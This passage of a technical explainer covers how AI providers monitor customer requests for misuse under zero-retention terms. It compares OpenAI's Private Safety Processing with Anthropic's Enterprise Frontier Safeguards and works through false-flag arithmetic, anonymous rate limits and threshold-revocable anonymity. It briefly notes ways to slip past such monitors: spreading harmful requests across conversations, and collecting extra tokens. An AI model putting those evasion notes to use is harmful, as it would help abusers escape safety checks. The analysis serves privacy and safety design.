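| Safety Retention | OpenAI withdraws ZDR to investigate or prevent severe risks | OpenAI may keep whatever its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it |

OpenAI must notify the customer in writing before it imposes either of the last two. A developer who tells users that OpenAI keeps nothing has to correct that promise when the notice arrives.

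Google chose a different compromise. OpenRouter reports that since October 18, 2026, Google has been able to keep flagged prompts to its models on Vertex, its cloud platform, for up to 90 days. If the budgeting app reaches a Google model through Vertex and a classifier wrongly flags the loan email, Google could still have the email three months later.

### How Private Safety Processing handles a request

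Suppose OpenAI has approved the budgeting app's developer for ZDR with PSP. As OpenAI described the system in August, the borrower's request would go through these steps:

1. The developer sets up storage that it controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
2. The borrower sends her question and the model answers. Automated filters check this exchange on its own, as they did before PSP.
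3. The exchange goes into the developer's storage.
4. Automated systems examine it alongside related exchanges.
5. If they find a pattern that suggests misuse, the developer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
6. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The developer can investigate with its own records, and can send OpenAI some of the content if it wants to appeal.

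#### Where the analysis runs

Some machine has to decrypt the loan email again for step 4. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it". OpenAI's August promise was about its employees, and the announcement didn't specify who operates the machines that do the analysis or whether those machines use a TEE. Without one, an intruder or a dishonest administrator might be able to read the email during the analysis, even if neither could open the stored copy.

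#### What leaves

A signal with eight categories and four levels of severity would have 32 possible values, so it could carry at most 5 bits, far too few to reveal the loan email. But a report of "cyberattack, severe" about a named company could be damaging even without further detail.

#### Who can change the rules

OpenAI decides what its classifiers look for. As of August, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed its criteria for considering something a cyberattack or unsafe. A customer who accepted the monitoring in September could not tell from the category labels whether the classifiers were flagging more kinds of request in December.

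#### What outsiders can verify

As of August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, and its documentation now refers customers to one. A buyer should look there for where the analysis runs, how the rules are changed, and any attestation that the customer's own software can check before it releases a key. In a Chinese trade report, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, calls PSP's design entirely feasible, since security companies have worked from derived signals for a generation. He expects verifying it to be the difficult part.

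This arrangement may create a copy of the borrower's email that wouldn't otherwise exist. With plain ZDR, the developer could have deleted the email after receiving the answer, but PSP requires the developer to store it for the analysis, and a small app company may protect it less well than OpenAI would. Neither AI company has addressed whether someone suing it could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers.

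### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards differs

EFS also has automated systems that analyze stored conversations over a rolling window for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. The main difference is that Anthropic's flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff decide what to do.

Banks strongly influenced this choice. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-sector security group spent months working with Anthropic on the requirements. One of their questions was "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Many regulated companies are allowed to show privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports only to people with the right clearance, which their own reviewers already have.

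The arrangement suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen password. It works less well if the customer is the criminal, because if the scammer runs a company with its own account, the warning about his loan letters goes to him. Anthropic checks whether each organization is eligible, which should exclude some fraudulent companies, but its announcement doesn't specify what Anthropic itself learns from a flag. With PSP, OpenAI would at least receive the category and severity.

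A buyer should also ask which parts of EFS are switched on. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a company could truthfully say it uses EFS while leaving Anthropic's human review in place.

### Where both programs stood in December 2026

In the first week of December, Anthropic was still rolling out EFS to customers in phases. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* invites organizations to apply but does not guarantee them access. It gives the fall as the target for broad availability, and fall had not yet ended.

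PSP has become a documented option for approved customers of OpenAI's developer platform. OpenAI groups it with Private Inference, its version of attested inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a small group of customers began testing Private Inference on November 25 and that OpenAI had given no date for general release. A Chinese news report from the following day, *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026), describes it as an alpha version without a published price.

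PSP limits what OpenAI's staff can learn from monitoring, while Private Inference is meant to keep OpenAI from reading the text while the model processes it. In December, a customer could have PSP without Private Inference. Neither was available to a borrower using her own ChatGPT account.

### Images that a company must report

US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and this duty overrides ZDR. OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them. If its classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to examine, even if the customer has ZDR or Private Retention with PSP.

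OpenRouter's planned screening is broader because it covers every request to a model. OpenRouter rules out keeping the content for general purposes or for training.

These exceptions are narrow, but a classifier can make mistakes. If it wrongly flags a photo of a child's rash that a parent sent to a medical app with ZDR, a stranger could look at the photo.

Screening also conflicts with encryption. If the borrower's phone encrypts her request to a TEE at the far end, OpenRouter receives text and images it can't read, and its scan finds nothing. The scan could move into the TEE, but a report to the authorities needs the image itself. The attested software would then need permission to send a user's content to a person outside the TEE, and a bug in the code that does this could expose much more than a 5-bit signal would.

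### Why most flags are false

Harmful requests are rare, so even an excellent filter mostly flags innocent people. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | About 10,000 |

Only 99 of about 10,100 flags are correct, or roughly 1%. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

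Real filters can be much worse than this one, as Llama Guard 3 was in the proof-of-guardrail experiment.

Checking every flag would take about 500 hours at three minutes each. A second filter could reduce the work. If it also caught 99% of harmful requests and repeated only 1% of the false alarms, about 98 true flags and 100 false ones would remain. But two filters tend to make the same mistakes. For example, a nurse's question about a fatal dose might set off both.

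Because so many flags are wrong, reviewers read the conversations of about 100 innocent people for every guilty one, whether they work for Anthropic or the customer. If they work for the customer, though, those innocent people may be their colleagues. An employee who asks her company's assistant about a loan might rather have a stranger at Anthropic read the question than someone from her own security department.

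If nobody reads the conversations, the AI company has to act on flags that are usually wrong. OpenAI leaves it to the customer to investigate and appeal. But to convince OpenAI that a flag was false, the customer may have to show it the content the system was meant to protect.

Counting flags helps only if each person's flags are counted separately. A company that sends a million harmless requests should expect about 1,000 false flags, give or take about 32 by chance. A scammer on its staff who sent 20 harmful requests would add about 20 flags, too few to notice in the total. But if he made 200 requests in all, a count of his flags alone would be expected to include only 0.2 false ones, so 20 would stand out. A monitor that can link requests to one user therefore needs to show reviewers far fewer innocent conversations.

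### Limiting misuse without a stored history

Customer-held logs don't suit a personal assistant like Siri, because no employer or app developer stands between the user and the service to hold them. Other methods can work there, but each detects less misuse.

A filter inside the TEE can refuse a harmful request without reporting it. A false alarm then denies the user an answer but doesn't expose her question. The filter can also compare messages within one conversation, so the scammer would have to spread his requests over several conversations.

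A service can limit how many anonymous tokens each customer gets. This slows attacks that rely on repeatedly rewording a request, since 300 attempts take ten days at 30 requests a day. The limit doesn't stop a single harmful request, and it fails if people can collect extra credentials, as researchers did with more than 60 of PCC's long-lived tokens. A service can also refuse to renew an abused token, which in effect bans the user without identifying them.

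#### Anonymity that ends after repeated flags

*Revocable anonymity* hides a user's identity until some condition is met. In the simplest version, the phone encrypts the user's account number to a key that two organizations share, and they decrypt it together if both agree. The user has to trust that they won't agree too easily and that no government will compel them both.

Mathematics can enforce a condition without leaving the decision to anyone. The phone picks a secret number, *s*, and treats the account number as the start of a line:

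*y* = *account number* + *s* · *x* mod *p*

Here *p* is a public prime number. With each request, the phone encrypts a new point (*x*, *y*) from this line to the TEE, along with a label that is the same for all of that user's points. The TEE releases the point and the label only if its filter flags the request. One point fits every possible account number equally well, but two points determine the line.

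For example, let *p* = 101, the account number 42 and *s* = 17. A flagged request with *x* = 3 releases *y* = 93, which reveals nothing about the account. A second with *x* = 5 releases *y* = 26. The company can now calculate

*s* = (26 − 93) / (5 − 3) mod 101 = 17

and then 93 − 17 · 3 = 42. To require more flags before the identity appears, the designer can replace the line with a more complicated curve. The phone also has to prove that it used its real account number, without revealing that number.

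False alarms make the threshold hard to choose. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate above, a user who sends 3,000 harmless requests a year will get three false flags on average. If the false alarms are independent, a threshold of two flags would identify about 80% of such users within a year. A threshold of ten would identify only about 0.1% of them, but a careful criminal could set off nine flags without being identified. False alarms also tend to cluster, so a novelist writing about a poisoner could reach ten in one afternoon.

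The four options compare as follows:

| Option | What it catches | What it misses | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter inside the TEE | Openly harmful requests, and patterns within one conversation | Harm spread over several conversations | Nothing, if it only refuses |
| Rate limit with anonymous tokens | Mass use and repeated rewording | A few well-chosen requests | That some unnamed user reached the limit |
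| Revocable anonymity | Users whom the filter flags repeatedly | Harm that the filter doesn't recognize, and criminals using someone else's account | The identity of a user who passes the threshold, including some innocent ones |
| Customer-held logs | Patterns across one customer's users and sessions | A dishonest customer, and possibly attacks spread over several customers | Conversations to the customer, and with PSP a signal to the AI company |

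A service can combine the first two with little loss of privacy. Together they would stop careless misuse, but the scammer who sends five innocent requests would probably still get his letter.

### Whether a filter can expand in secret

A filter that scans every private request is dangerous if its owner can change what it flags. A company might install it to flag plans for biological weapons, and a government could later order the company to flag plans for protests or strikes too. Users would see no difference, and outside researchers could not discover the change by examining the flagged requests, because nobody outside can read them.

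Attestation can make changes to the filter visible. If the measurement covers the filter's code, weights, list of categories and flagging threshold, changing any of them produces a new measurement, which the operator has to log publicly. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, argues that such mechanisms can give stronger guarantees than policy alone. He also lists software updates, appeals and trust boundaries among the remaining challenges.

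Updates are a particular problem because the classifier has to change as criminals change their methods. If a company updates it every week, the log will contain 52 changes a year, most of them legitimate. A new hash shows that the classifier has changed, but not what it now flags. Publishing the classifier would let outsiders study it, but the scammer could then practice on his own copy, as with a public guardrail.

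A company could keep the classifier secret and place it behind a small public program that controls what may leave the TEE. The program could allow only a fixed list of categories and report no more than, say, 0.2% of requests. If someone secretly widened the classifier to flag 1% of requests, the program would block the excess reports. An auditor could also run the old and new classifiers inside a TEE on a private collection of harmless requests, including questions about protests and strikes, and publish how many each flagged.

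These measures wouldn't detect every abuse. A government interested in one small group might need to flag only one request in a million, which is well below the limit. The classifier could report those requests under "cyberattack", and the auditor would notice only if the test collection included requests like them.
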